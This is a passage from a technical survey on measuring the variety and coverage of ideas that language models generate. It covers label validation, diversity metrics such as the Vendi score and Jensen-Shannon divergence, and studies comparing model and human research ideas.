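Recent models do well on simple questions. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, and 13 language models labelled the same texts under the same written rules. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. On the seven studies where the three researchers agreed most, their alpha averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against their labels. On the other seven studies, the researchers' alpha averaged only 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

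The models also tended to make mistakes on the texts that people disagreed about, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from unclear texts or rules. When the researchers rewrote the rules for one study, agreement among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models came close to that level. Two small, older models did worse with the longer rules. But each task was a yes-or-no question, and choosing among 49 cells gives a model many more wrong options.

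In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, when two people agreed on a label for a story or opinion piece, the AI chose the same label 82% of the time, and 95% of the time if the agreed label was not "neutral". Most of the labeling errors were therefore near the middle of the axis.

Overlapping categories give much worse results. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), a paper on labelling classroom talk, cites earlier work where precision ranged from 0.10 to 0.87 depending on the prompt and the category. Lambros and Wilson had three large models from 2024 and 2025 vote on each incident. Precision was 93% for prompt injection, in which hidden or hostile instructions override a system's own, but 13% for attacks on embedding databases, which the models confused with data poisoning. One rare category had only a single checked example, so its precision could plausibly be anywhere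 from 3% to 78%. A validation sample should therefore include extra items from rare cells.

The human labels need care too. Lambros and Wilson's reviewer judged each of 1,200 incidents before seeing the models' votes, to avoid being influenced by them. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, recommend also having a separate pair of people label a sample, to estimate how many errors come from the task itself. They also distinguish errors that put an item in a neighbouring category from larger ones, which basic kappa treats alike. In a grid with ordered axes, a thinly filled cell next to a crowded one is therefore especially suspect.

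### Cleaning up the rare cells

If the error rates are known, arithmetic can correct a cell's count. *AuAu* (2026), which tests language models for authoritarian leanings, uses the formula

true share = (measured share − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate).

The false positive rate is the share of outside items that the classifier wrongly puts in the cell, and the true positive rate is another name for recall. If the classifier puts 20 of 10,000 ideas in a cell, the cell's measured share is 0.2%. With a false positive rate of 0.1% and recall of 95%, its true share is about 0.1%, or 10 ideas. If the false positive rate were 0.2%, the true share would be zero.

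The correction therefore depends on an accurate estimate of a very small false positive rate. Checking 300 ideas from outside the category and finding no false positives would rule out only rates above about 1%, and the estimate here needs to be ten times finer. The formula also fails for a category that the classifier never uses, because both rates are then zero and the formula becomes 0 ÷ 0.

A minimum count is cruder but needs less information. In the 49-cell example, a truly empty cell reaches 20 false entries only about once in 200 cases, so a cell with 20 or more ideas is probably not empty. But a cell with five real ideas would usually fall below 20 too, so cells below the minimum should count as unconfirmed until someone has checked them.

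Relabelling with a second model and keeping only the ideas that both models put in the same cell removes many false entries. If the two models made unrelated errors at the same 5% rate, a cell that should be empty would keep about 0.01 false entries instead of 10. Their errors are probably related, though, since Nakamura and colleagues found that models and people struggle with the same texts. If the second model repeated a tenth of the first one's errors, the cell would keep about one false entry on average and would look filled 65% of the time.

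Asking the same model to judge an item several times is a limited check on its labels. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) treats repeated judgements of an item as correlated, and notes that a majority vote recovers the correct label only if the model is right more often than wrong both on items that fit the label and on items that don't. The smallest model in its tests accepted 79% of wrong answers. Even if that model's votes were independent, a majority vote of five would accept 93% of wrong answers.

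Reading the rare cells by hand is slower per idea, but it settles whether the generator reached them. Twenty empty cells with about ten false entries each contain roughly 200 ideas, which take a few hours to read. One idea that truly belongs in a cell is enough to show that the generator reached it, although the cell may still be a coverage gap if the reference set fills it far more often. Nakamura and colleagues suggest sending people the texts on which several models disagree. To find gaps, people should also read the rare cells on which the models agree, since two models can make the same mistake.

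### One idea in several cells

Correct labels can still overstate variety if the categories overlap. Lambros and Wilson give the example of a deepfake video that spreads political lies. Their list has separate categories for misinformation, the use of AI as a weapon, and getting past a safety filter by using video. The deepfake fits the first two and may also fit the third. Similarly, three rewordings of a proposal that outside auditors examine a model could fill three cells if one stresses the tests, another the continuing checks after release, and a third the law that requires them.

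A similarity filter compares each new item with those already stored and rejects near-copies. Rainbow Teaming uses one to reject attacks that are too similar to the ones they came from. To prevent copies from inflating coverage, the filter has to compare each new item with the whole archive, because copies inflate coverage when they fill different cells. Keeping every item in a cell, not just the elite, also helps. If the elite turns out to be a copy, the next original idea in that cell can replace it, and the cell becomes empty only if it has no other original idea.

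The simplest filters count the edits needed to turn one text into another, or measure the distance between their embeddings. In their red-team work, Wang and colleagues argue that two attacks can be far apart by either measure without being different kinds of attack, and that the cut-off is hard to choose. They stopped using such a filter on their store of training examples and sorted the examples into cells instead. Sorting keeps different kinds of attack in the store, but one idea can still enter several cells, so a coverage study needs both the cells and a filter.

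A trained model can compare meaning more directly. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained a classifier to recognise equivalent solutions to mathematics problems, and it was right on 89% of 200 test examples. An archive with 49 elites has 1,176 pairs, so the same accuracy would produce about 130 wrong decisions. Such a classifier is therefore better used to choose pairs for a person to read than to delete ideas automatically.

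### Items that change cells

Some items end up in different cells when the same classifier labels them twice. Nakamura and colleagues found that, for most models, small changes to a prompt changed the labels more often on texts that people disagreed about. An attack may also change cells if its risk category comes from the target's response, because the target may respond differently each time.

MAP-Elites tends to keep mislabelled items. Suppose an idea belongs in a crowded cell, but the classifier puts it in an empty neighbouring cell 10% of the time. If the search produces 30 similar ideas, there is a 96% chance that at least one lands in the empty cell. It then stays there, because MAP-Elites replaces an item only when a better one lands in the same cell.

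The remedy is to measure the elites again. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* keeps three evaluations of each stored text, compares texts by their median quality score and re-evaluates 10% of the elites in every round. Named categories have no median, so the most frequent label is the natural substitute. An elite whose most frequent label belongs to another cell should move there and compete with that cell's occupant. For a final coverage figure, a researcher could label every elite five times and count only those that land in the same cell at least four times. The misplaced idea above would then be counted in the wrong cell about once in 2,000 attempts.

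The number of repeats worth running depends on how stable the descriptor is. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis ran up to 400 robot controllers 32 times each and measured how far each controller's position on the axes moved. Positions were usually much more stable on their learned axes than on those of other methods. On the one task where they varied the number of runs per controller, using 2, 5 or 10 made little difference to the QD-score. A similar pilot with perhaps 50 ideas would show how often a text classifier changes its labels between runs. It would not show whether the labels are right, since a classifier that never uses a category can give the same wrong label every time.

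## Computing how varied a set of ideas is

A checked grid shows which cells are empty, but comparing two generators usually requires a number. Many researchers skip the grid and compute variety directly from the texts' embeddings. These measures capture different properties, and the most popular one can score a set of two ideas as more varied than a set of ten.

### Average distance between ideas

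The similarity s of two embeddings is usually the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Their cosine distance is d = 1 − s. For n ideas,

mean pairwise distance = (sum of d over all pairs) ÷ (n(n − 1) ÷ 2).

This is the average distance between two different ideas picked at random from the set.

The mean distance between pairs of texts can be lower for a set with five times as many ideas. Suppose one generator writes 100 texts that contain only two ideas, with 50 texts for each. Texts with the same idea are at distance 0, and texts with different ideas are at distance 1. Of the 4,950 pairs, 50 × 50 = 2,500 join different ideas, so the mean distance is 2,500 ÷ 4,950, or about 0.51. A second generator writes ten texts for each of ten ideas, and any two different ideas are at distance 0.5. Now 4,500 pairs join different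 ideas, so the mean distance is 4,500 × 0.5 ÷ 4,950, or about 0.45.

*Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) has a similar example with 16 points in a square. Placing four points on each corner gives a mean distance of 0.91, the highest possible, while spreading them evenly over the square gives 0.71. A search that maximised mean distance would therefore leave the middle of the space empty.

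The measure can also fail to reflect progress during a search. Ishida, Makino and Sugiura (2026), in *QD-Rec*, built a system that recommends items, such as companies that Disney might buy, and gives a written reason for each. It adds a recommendation to an archive if a language model judges it new compared with its nearest neighbours, or better than the nearest one. Over runs of 1,000 evaluations, the archive kept growing, but mean distance changed little after the first 100 or so. They write that this is probably because later entries were distinct but lay within the region the archive already spanned.

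In the Disney test, two versions of the search ended with nearly the same mean distance, 0.353 and 0.352. Their archives held 135 and 214 recommendations, which occupied 18% and 26% of a shared grid of 625 cells. A lenient judge could have let near-copies into the larger archive, but most of them would have landed in cells that were already occupied.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures. They built sets of 10,000 items each, with the sets differing in only one respect: the number of kinds, how evenly the items were spread over them, or how different the kinds were. They then scored how well each measure ranked the sets by diversity, with 1 for a perfect ranking. On sentences from Wikipedia, the best measure, which summarises a network built from the embeddings, averaged 0.88. Mean pairwise distance scored about half as high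 on these sentences as on simulated data, and the researchers advise against using it.

### Counting distinct ideas

A simpler approach is to count the ideas that do not repeat an earlier one:

share of non-duplicates = (ideas with no earlier idea more similar than a threshold) ÷ n.

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) reports the best-known count of distinct ideas. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 4,000 research ideas on each of seven topics, and only about 200 per topic (5%) were not duplicates at a similarity threshold of 0.8, even though the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and asked the model not to repeat them. The figure is now dated because it describes a 2024 model.

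The count does not depend on how far apart the surviving ideas are. Two hundred non-duplicates could span a whole field or all be variations on one method that fall just below the threshold. The count can also change with the order of the ideas. A similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. If the generator writes four ideas at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees, in that order, each one after the first duplicates the one before it, and the count is one. If the idea at 60 degrees comes second, the count is two.

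The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng proposed in *The Vendi Score* (2022), needs no threshold. It estimates how many completely different ideas a set is worth. The calculation starts with a table of the similarities between all n ideas and divides every entry by n. The eigenvalues of this table, λ₁ to λₙ, add up to 1 and describe how much of the set lies along each independent direction. Then

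Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ),

leaving out any eigenvalue that is zero. Ten unrelated ideas score 10, and ten copies of one idea score 1. In the example above, the generator with two ideas has two eigenvalues of 0.5 and scores 2. The generator with ten ideas has one eigenvalue of 0.55 and nine of 0.05, which gives 5.3. The score is below ten because the ideas are half alike.

Moving an idea away from all the others can lower the Vendi score. Mironov and Prokhorenkova give an example with three points on a circle, where the score falls from 1.941 to 1.916. In their example, the score falls because two of the points are more than a right angle apart, and opposite directions count as the same in the Vendi score. Such pairs have negative similarity, which is rare between real ideas, so the flaw may matter little in practice.

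Another option is to join all the ideas with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and add up the lengths of the links. Su and colleagues recommend this for detecting both the number of kinds and the differences between them. They also recommend the average distance from each idea to its nearest neighbour for detecting the number of kinds, but that measure fails when every idea has an exact copy:

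| | Two ideas, 50 texts each | Ten ideas, 10 texts each |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Mean distance to nearest neighbour | 0 | 0 |
| Share of non-duplicates | 2% | 10% |
| Vendi score | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| Length of minimum spanning tree | 1.0 | 4.5 |

Mironov and Prokhorenkova set three requirements for a diversity measure: larger distances between items must raise the score, a duplicate must contribute less to the score than any new item, and a tiny change in distance must not make the score jump. None of the existing measures they checked met all three. They constructed two that did, but both take too long to compute for practical use. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) has since proved that another measure meets the requirements for ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distances.

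### Distance from the reference ideas

All the measures so far describe the generated set on its own. To find what is missing without a grid, a researcher can take each idea r in a reference set and look for the closest generated idea:

gap(r) = the smallest d(r, x) over all generated ideas x.

Reading the reference ideas with the largest gaps shows what the generator missed and whether those ideas are worth having. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) calculated the gap between each of 200 product ideas by students and the closest GPT-4 idea, and found that shoppers were less interested in buying the products with the largest gaps.

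Even two people's ideas on the same subject are some distance apart, so a gap should be compared with a baseline. The natural one is the distance from r to the nearest other human idea, using equal numbers of human and generated ideas. The measure also doesn't account for how often a subject comes up. If 50 human proposals concern insurance and the generator wrote only one, that one may be close to all 50, in which case insurance will look well covered.

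### Measures on a grid

The earlier sample of 500 safety proposals fell into four of nine cells. Suppose a reference set of human proposals fills eight. Each cell below gives the generator's share first and the human share second:

| | Training | Monitoring | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 58% / 25% | 1% / 15% | 0% / 5% |
| Misuse | 26% / 20% | 15% / 15% | 0% / 10% |
| Theft of weights | 0% / 0% | 0% / 5% | 0% / 5% |

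Coverage, the share of cells filled, is 4/9 (44%) for the generator and 8/9 (89%) for people, however many proposals each cell holds.

*Normalised entropy* measures how evenly the ideas are spread. With pₖ for the share of ideas in cell k and K for the number of cells,

normalised entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ ÷ ln K,

where empty cells add nothing to the sum. The result is 1 when all cells are equally full and 0 when one cell holds everything. Here the generator scores 0.45 and people score 0.87. K has to include the empty cells. Dividing by the logarithm of the four filled cells would raise the generator's score to 0.72, and a generator that split its output evenly between two cells would score a perfect 1. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026), which groups ideas into regions by their embeddings, fixes the number of regions in advance, so that reaching more of them raises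 the score. Entropy depends only on the sizes of the shares, so a generator with the same four percentages in different cells would also score 0.45.

The *Gini-Simpson index* is the chance that two ideas picked at random belong to different cells:

Gini-Simpson index = 1 − Σ pₖ².

It is 0.57 for the generator and 0.84 for people. He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, who use it to describe the weaknesses they find in AI agents, correct it for small samples. With nₖ ideas in cell k and N in total, the corrected index is

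1 − Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) ÷ (N(N − 1)).

For five ideas in five different cells, this raises the index from 0.8 to 1. For the 500 proposals it makes almost no difference.

The Gini-Simpson index is poor at detecting rare kinds of ideas because squaring makes small shares negligible. If the five proposals on monitoring for deception had been about training against deception instead, coverage would have dropped from 44% to 33%, normalised entropy from 0.45 to 0.43, and the Gini-Simpson index only from 0.57 to 0.56. He and colleagues report both entropy and the index because entropy responds more to rare categories and the index to dominant ones.

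### Difference from a reference set on a grid

*Total variation distance* compares the generator's shares pₖ with the reference shares qₖ:

total variation distance = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|.

It is 0.39 in the example, which means that 39% of the generator's proposals would have to move to other cells to match the human distribution. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, use this measure together with normalised entropy and the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. The divergence compares both distributions with their average, mₖ = (pₖ + qₖ) ÷ 2:

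Jensen-Shannon divergence = ½ Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ ÷ mₖ) + ½ Σ qₖ log₂(qₖ ÷ mₖ).

A cell where a distribution's share is zero adds nothing to that distribution's sum. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no cell in common. If a pool has equal numbers of human and generated proposals, identifying a proposal's source takes one bit of information. The divergence is how much of that bit you learn, on average, from knowing the proposal's cell. In the example, it is 0.23.

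Jensen-Shannon divergence gives more weight to empty cells than total variation distance does. The four cells that only people fill account for about a third of the total variation distance but more than half of the divergence. A generator that overproduces common kinds of ideas can therefore have the same total variation distance as one that omits several kinds, but the one with omissions will usually have a higher divergence.

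Neither number shows the direction of a difference, so a generator that wrote the human kinds of idea plus many that people never thought of would also be far from the reference set. Both measures treat all cells as equally different from each other, so a proposal in a neighbouring cell counts the same as one on an unrelated subject. Listing the differences cell by cell avoids the first problem and is more useful for finding gaps. In the example, the largest shortfall is in monitoring for deception, which is 14 percentage points below the human share but not empty.

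### Embedding model, text length and sample size

Distances from different embedding models are not comparable. When Ishida and colleagues repeated the Disney search with another embedding model, using a smaller language model to write the reasons both times, the mean distance was 0.52 instead of 0.32. The Vendi score also depends on the embedding model. If a model placed the ten ideas in the earlier example at similarity 0.8 instead of 0.5, their score would fall from 5.3 to 2.4. Even the ranking of the measures can change. Su and colleagues found that mean pairwise distance tracked evenness poorly with one embedding model and well with another.

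Embeddings may also capture wording or subject more than the kind of idea. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) tested whether three measures placed mathematical solutions farther apart when their approaches differed than when they shared an approach. Cosine distance did worst, and counting shared word sequences usually did better. This is a hard case, however, because solutions to one problem share a subject. Terwiesch and colleagues had a language model rephrase all 400 of their human and GPT-4 product ideas, and 80% to 90% of the difference in diversity between the two groups remained, so wording explained little of it.

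Su and colleagues tested only single sentences, so their rankings may not hold for full proposals. Proposals written to one template share headings and stock phrases, which probably makes them look more alike than their ideas are. A sensible precaution is to have one model summarise every idea, human and generated, in the same format and at the same length, and then embed the summaries.

Sample size affects nearly every measure. Adding ideas can raise coverage but never lower it, and can reduce the distance from a reference idea to the nearest generated idea but never increase it. The share of non-duplicates tends to fall as ideas are added, because later ideas have more earlier ones to repeat. In the work by Si and colleagues, this share fell with each new batch, so their 5% at 4,000 ideas cannot be compared with another model's share at 100. Small samples also exaggerate differences between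 distributions. Two random samples of 100 proposals from the human distribution in the table would differ by a total variation distance of about 0.14 on average, compared with about 0.04 for two samples of 1,000.

Sets being compared should be equal in size. Terwiesch and colleagues generated 2,000 ideas with each newer model and drew 100 at random to compare with other sets of 100. Drawing many such samples and averaging the results would also show how much the score depends on which ideas are drawn. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of the gap between people and models depended on both the measure and the number of ideas in the pool.

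Measured diversity also depends on which ideas the researcher pools. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, gave models sets of eight papers to read before proposing research. Compared with reading nothing, this lowered the mean distance among five ideas based on the same papers by 6% to 18%. When they pooled 50 ideas based on different sets of papers, four of their five ways of choosing papers raised the mean distance by 10% to 18%. A comparison therefore needs to state which ideas it pools, because the same ideas can support opposite conclusions about whether reading papers increases diversity.

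| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How far apart are two ideas on average? | Mean pairwise distance |
| How much of the output repeats earlier output? | Share of non-duplicates |
| How many completely different ideas is the set worth? | Vendi score |
| Which human ideas have no close generated counterpart? | Distance from each reference idea to the nearest generated one |
| How many of the listed kinds appear at all? | Coverage |
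| How evenly do the ideas fill the grid? | Normalised entropy |
| How often do two random ideas differ in kind? | Gini-Simpson index |
| What share of ideas would have to change cells to match the reference set? | Total variation distance |
| How much does an idea's cell reveal about its source? | Jensen-Shannon divergence |

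## Which research ideas language models leave out

Chen and colleagues asked nine language models for research ideas. Depending on the model, 47% to 64% of the ideas were motivated by a need to connect separate lines of research, compared with only 12.1% of 11,683 ideas from published papers.

### A grid of 49 kinds of research idea

About half of the human ideas came from papers at three machine learning conferences, and the rest from *Nature Communications*, a natural science journal. A language model extracted each paper's main idea and rewrote it as a short proposal with a motivation and a method. It also picked out about six earlier papers that had probably led to the idea. Each of the nine models then proposed one new idea from the titles and abstracts of each set of earlier papers. Because each human idea is compared with model ideas based on the same earlier papers, differences in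 subject matter should have little effect on the comparison.

For the grid, the researchers drafted 11 motivations and 9 kinds of method from the advice that American research agencies give to applicants. They tried these labels on 150 papers, with an "other" option for ideas that fitted none of them. After merging near-duplicates and dropping labels that suited only one field, they had seven of each, or 49 cells. Two of the models used the labels this often:

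| Why the work is needed | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge: separate lines of research could be connected | 49.7% | 52.2% |
| Explanation: nobody knows why something happens | 31.8% | 26.2% |
| Risk: current approaches are unreliable or unsafe | 8.4% | 9.5% |
| Evidence: the field cannot measure or test something | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| Resources: cost, data or computing power limits progress | 3.5% | 1.6% |
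| Scope: earlier work makes narrow or unrealistic assumptions | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Puzzle: findings conflict, or something fails unexpectedly | 1.0% | 3.3% |

| What the work does | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis: combines existing approaches | 38.7% | 22.5% |
| Artifact: builds a tool, system or material | 29.1% | 33.1% |
| Empirical mapping: measures or compares | 22.0% | 22.8% |
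| Robustification: makes something more reliable | 3.5% | 8.3% |
| Scope extension: makes earlier work apply more widely | 2.9% | 6.7% |
| Optimisation: searches for a better or cheaper solution | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| Formal derivation: offers a theory, proof or definition | 1.4% | 1.9% |

GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine models, labelled all the ideas, including its own. Its average kappa with two of the researchers was 0.84 for motivations and 0.81 for methods. These figures may overstate the agreement, because the researchers used the same 150 papers that had shaped the labels and could see the model's label when judging whether it was acceptable. Even so, labelling errors would have to be very common, and nearly all in one direction, to turn 12% into 50%.

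### The kinds that models underproduce

Synthesis was the main method in 5.1% of human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of model ideas, depending on the model. Bridge ideas were most overrepresented among model ideas in machine learning, where they made up 14.0% of human ideas and 59% to 82% of model ideas. In *Nature Communications*, they made up 10.2% of human ideas and 24% to 54% of model ideas.

On the motivation axis, the total variation distance between DeepSeek-V4-Flash's ideas and people's is 0.400, or 40%. The model's surplus of bridge ideas is also about 40 percentage points (52.2% minus 12.1%), so it accounts for the whole distance, and none of the other six motivations can be noticeably more common in the model's ideas than in people's.

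The published distances and entropies also imply that explanation motivates roughly 31% to 36% of human ideas, which is fairly close to the two models' shares. Most of the shortfall is therefore in the other five motivations (risk, evidence, resources, scope and puzzles), which together account for 52% to 57% of human ideas but only 19% of Qwen3-8B's and 22% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's.

Chen and colleagues also had a model reduce each proposal to one sentence, then compared the main verbs. "Integrate" was the main verb in 34.2% of the two models' ideas and 2.4% of human ideas. "Replace" was the main verb in 0.9% of the models' ideas and 9.1% of human ideas, and "decouple" in 0.2% and 2.3%. People more often replaced one part of an existing method with something better, or separated two effects that earlier work had mixed together.

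Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas scored slightly better than the human ones for naming a precise problem and avoiding stock phrases, although a model gave the scores. But the total variation distance between its motivations and the human ones was 0.351, a difference that someone reading the ideas one at a time could easily miss.

The original prompt may have encouraged synthesis, because it described the model as "skilled at synthesizing ideas". With more neutral wording, the share of bridge ideas fell from 49.7% to 44.9% for Qwen3-8B but rose from 52.2% to 54.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Letting the models reason for longer raised the share to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On a smaller set, replacing abstracts with summaries of the full papers also produced more bridge ideas.

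All these versions still showed a model several related papers at once and asked for a single idea, which may have encouraged it to connect the papers. Human authors had read more widely and learned from colleagues and failed experiments. Giving the models just one earlier paper would show how much of the effect comes from the task format.

### Thin cells and empty cells

Both models in the tables used all 14 labels, so no row or column of their grids is empty. Chen and colleagues report the two axes separately, so the tables don't show whether any of the 49 joint cells is empty.

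A rough estimate is possible by assuming that an idea's motivation has no influence on its method. Qwen3-8B wrote 121 puzzle ideas and 168 formal derivations. The cell where they meet would then hold about

121 × 168 ÷ 11,683 ≈ 1.7

ideas, and would have an 18% chance of being empty. The thinnest cell for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, formal derivations that address limited resources, would hold about 3.5 ideas and have a 3% chance of being empty. The true counts could be higher or lower, because some motivations suit some methods better than others. Labelling errors could also hide an empty cell, since an error rate of only 1% would add about two false entries to each cell. The evidence therefore shows that these models rarely produce some kinds of research idea, but not that they never produce them.

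### Proposals compared with the next year's papers

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports joint counts on a finer grid. It gave language models the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025, asked for proposals, and compared them with 11,566 papers that appeared in the same areas between January and August 2026. Six models worked as agents, with up to 20 steps each to search the literature and draft a proposal. Some agents received no direction, some a topic, and some an overview of the field's most common tasks and methods. A fourth group received topics and could also read proposals from an earlier round. The agents wrote more than 90,000 proposals in total.

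For one area, automated research, the team tagged each document with its tasks and methods. The 1,136 human papers used 2,871 different combinations of task and method. In 1,136 proposals, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents covered 299 of these combinations (10%) when they had no direction and 889 (31%) when they had topics and access to earlier proposals.

The second set of proposals still covered a wide range. It used 3,441 combinations, more than the human papers did, and 2,552 of them appeared in no human paper. It also included 155 of the 200 human tasks and 178 of the 268 human methods, so the agents used most of the same tasks and methods but often combined them differently. Part of this range comes from the tagging, which gave each proposal about twice as many combinations as a human paper. The 31% coverage is also hard to judge without knowing how many of the 2,871 human combinations another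 1,136 human papers would have included. That share is probably well below 100%, because many combinations are rare.

The team's main measure, idea matching, does have a human baseline. A model summarised every paper and proposal in five parts: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A second model compared each human paper with the five most similar proposals and recorded which parts matched. Rare kinds of match count for more, with a weight of

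w = −log₂ p,

where p is the share of human papers that match another human paper on that part. In research on machine learning systems, 28.3% of papers shared a problem with another paper and 4.0% shared an approach, so the weights are 1.8 and 4.6. The final score is the weighted share of the human papers' parts that some proposal matched.

The human papers scored only 10.5% to 13.9% when compared with one another, depending on the area. The models averaged about 18% of that level, or roughly 2% in absolute terms. Four of the six models came out in 2026 and might have been trained on some of the papers, but this doesn't seem to have raised their scores. They reached 14% of the human level, compared with 26% for the two older models.

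The comparison favoured people because each set of 300 proposals was compared with between 1,136 and 5,188 papers. Zhong and colleagues therefore had two of the models write as many proposals as there were papers, making the sets 3.8 to 17 times larger. Matching rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level, so the difference in set size explains only a small part of the gap.

### Problems and approaches

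The proposals matched human papers on problems far more often than on approaches. Zhong and colleagues conclude that language models can find the directions a field will take but rarely arrive at its concrete methods. In one example, a small device runs an AI model made of many specialised parts, called experts, which it has to load from slow storage. The method in a human paper was to retrain the component that chooses the experts so that it would reuse recent ones. Qwen3.8-27B proposed leaving the model unchanged and trying to predict which experts it would need next. Another of Qwen3.8-27B's proposals did match the human approach, so Qwen3.8-27B was able to produce it.

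Human papers also share problems more often than approaches, by a factor of 3.5 to 7, so dividing each model's figure by the human one is a fairer test. Averaged over the four areas, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached about 9% of the human level on problems and 5% on approaches, which fits the claim that approaches are the main weakness. But Llama 4 Scout did better on approaches, at about 33% of the human level, than on problems, at about 26%. Detailed figures are available for only these two models, so the claim is less secure than the overall gap in matching.

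Proposals also rarely offered a theory or argued that a field should change its priorities. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite proposed a new method at least 99% of the time in every area. In automated research, building benchmarks made up 27% of undirected DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents' method tags, compared with 7% of people's.

### The quality of the missing ideas

A gap matters more if the missing ideas are good ones. Eleven experienced reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 human papers for Zhong and colleagues without being told which was which. Each document received two reviews, and the team converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 100:

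| | Overall rating | Feasibility | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers that a proposal matched | 50.0 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
| Human papers that no proposal matched | 49.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 |
| Proposals that matched a human paper | 39.2 | 66.2 | 54.2 |
| Proposals that matched no human paper | 37.9 | 61.5 | 46.6 |

The human ideas that the models missed were about as good as those they reached, so the models were not simply skipping weaker work. Proposals unlike any human paper had the lowest expected success, which suggests that most were not good ideas that people had overlooked. However, their overall rating was only 1.3 points below that of the other proposals, and each row covers 48 documents.

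The difference between papers and proposals is harder to interpret. Reviewers saw abstracts, and the abstract of a finished paper often reports that the method worked, which makes success look more likely. Reviewers also recognised AI authorship in 86% of proposal reviews, so the blinding was weak. Both problems affect comparisons between human and AI work more than comparisons within either group.

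Matching more human ideas does not mean that a model's ideas are better. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models but received the lowest overall rating, 22.5. Vague proposals may be easier to match because they contain fewer details that could differ.

### Plausible ideas from a narrow range

A model's ideas can fall well within the range of human ideas and still miss most of that range. Yang, Wenger and So (2026) measure these two properties separately in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*. They randomly split a collection of human answers into halves. One half is the reference set, and the other shows how much of that set a second group of people would cover. They embed both halves and the model's outputs, and count two answers as close if their embeddings lie within a fixed radius of each other. The *in-boundary rate* is the share of a model's outputs that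 are close to at least one reference answer. *Coverage* here is the share of reference answers that are close to at least one output.

They illustrate this with uses for a rope. Suppose four people suggest lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steers, making a swing, and wearing the rope as a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using the rope as a lash. Two of the model's three ideas are close to a human one, so the in-boundary rate is 67%. Three of the four human ideas are close to one of the model's, because both human lassoing ideas are close to its lassoing idea, so coverage is 75%.

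In the experiments, five models listed uses for a rope, named unrelated words and wrote Harry Potter fan fiction. On average, 94% to 98% of their outputs fell within the human range, compared with 90% to 93% for the second group of people. But the models covered only 35% to 47% of the human answers, while the second group covered about 89%. The most extreme case on the rope task was Qwen2.5-7B at a low temperature, which makes a model's choices less random. Its rope uses fell within the human range 99.6% of the time but covered only 9.5% of the human answers.

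The models fell furthest behind on unusual answers, those with few similar human answers. In the fan fiction, the passages a model missed were more likely to contain sentence fragments and characters from outside the Harry Potter books. Some of that difference may arise because the human passages came from a fan website and were not written to the model's prompt.

These models were small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and none of the tasks involved research, so the percentages don't carry over to research ideas. The comparison with a second human group does carry over, and it would supply the baseline missing from the 2,871 combinations of task and method. Zhong and colleagues' papers could be split in half to measure how much of one half the other covers. An equal number of proposals could then be tested the same way.

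### Combinations that nobody is likely to propose

Research communities have habits too, so some sensible ideas may be missing from both human papers and model output. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) look for such ideas by separating coherence (whether the parts of an idea fit together) from availability (whether an existing group of researchers is likely to think of it). They divided 16,068 papers about language models into 273 recurring building blocks, such as a training technique or a way of testing. Any three blocks form a possible idea, giving about 3.35 million combinations.

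One small neural network learned coherence from the blocks that appear together in papers. Another learned availability from the blocks that 39,791 authors had used. The team's method, called alien sampling, ranks every combination by a weighted mix of high coherence and low availability, and keeps the top 300. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each chose 300 combinations from the full list of blocks, first in 300 separate requests and then in one long request where the model could see its earlier choices. The Vendi score gives the effective number of distinct ideas:

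| | Building blocks used, out of 273 | Effective number of ideas, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, separate requests | 85 | 56.5 |
| Claude, one request | 235 | 197.9 |
| Gemini, separate requests | 118 | 97.4 |
| Gemini, one request | 120 | 182.7 |
| Alien sampling | 251 | 225.2 |
| Random choice | 266 | 250.4 |

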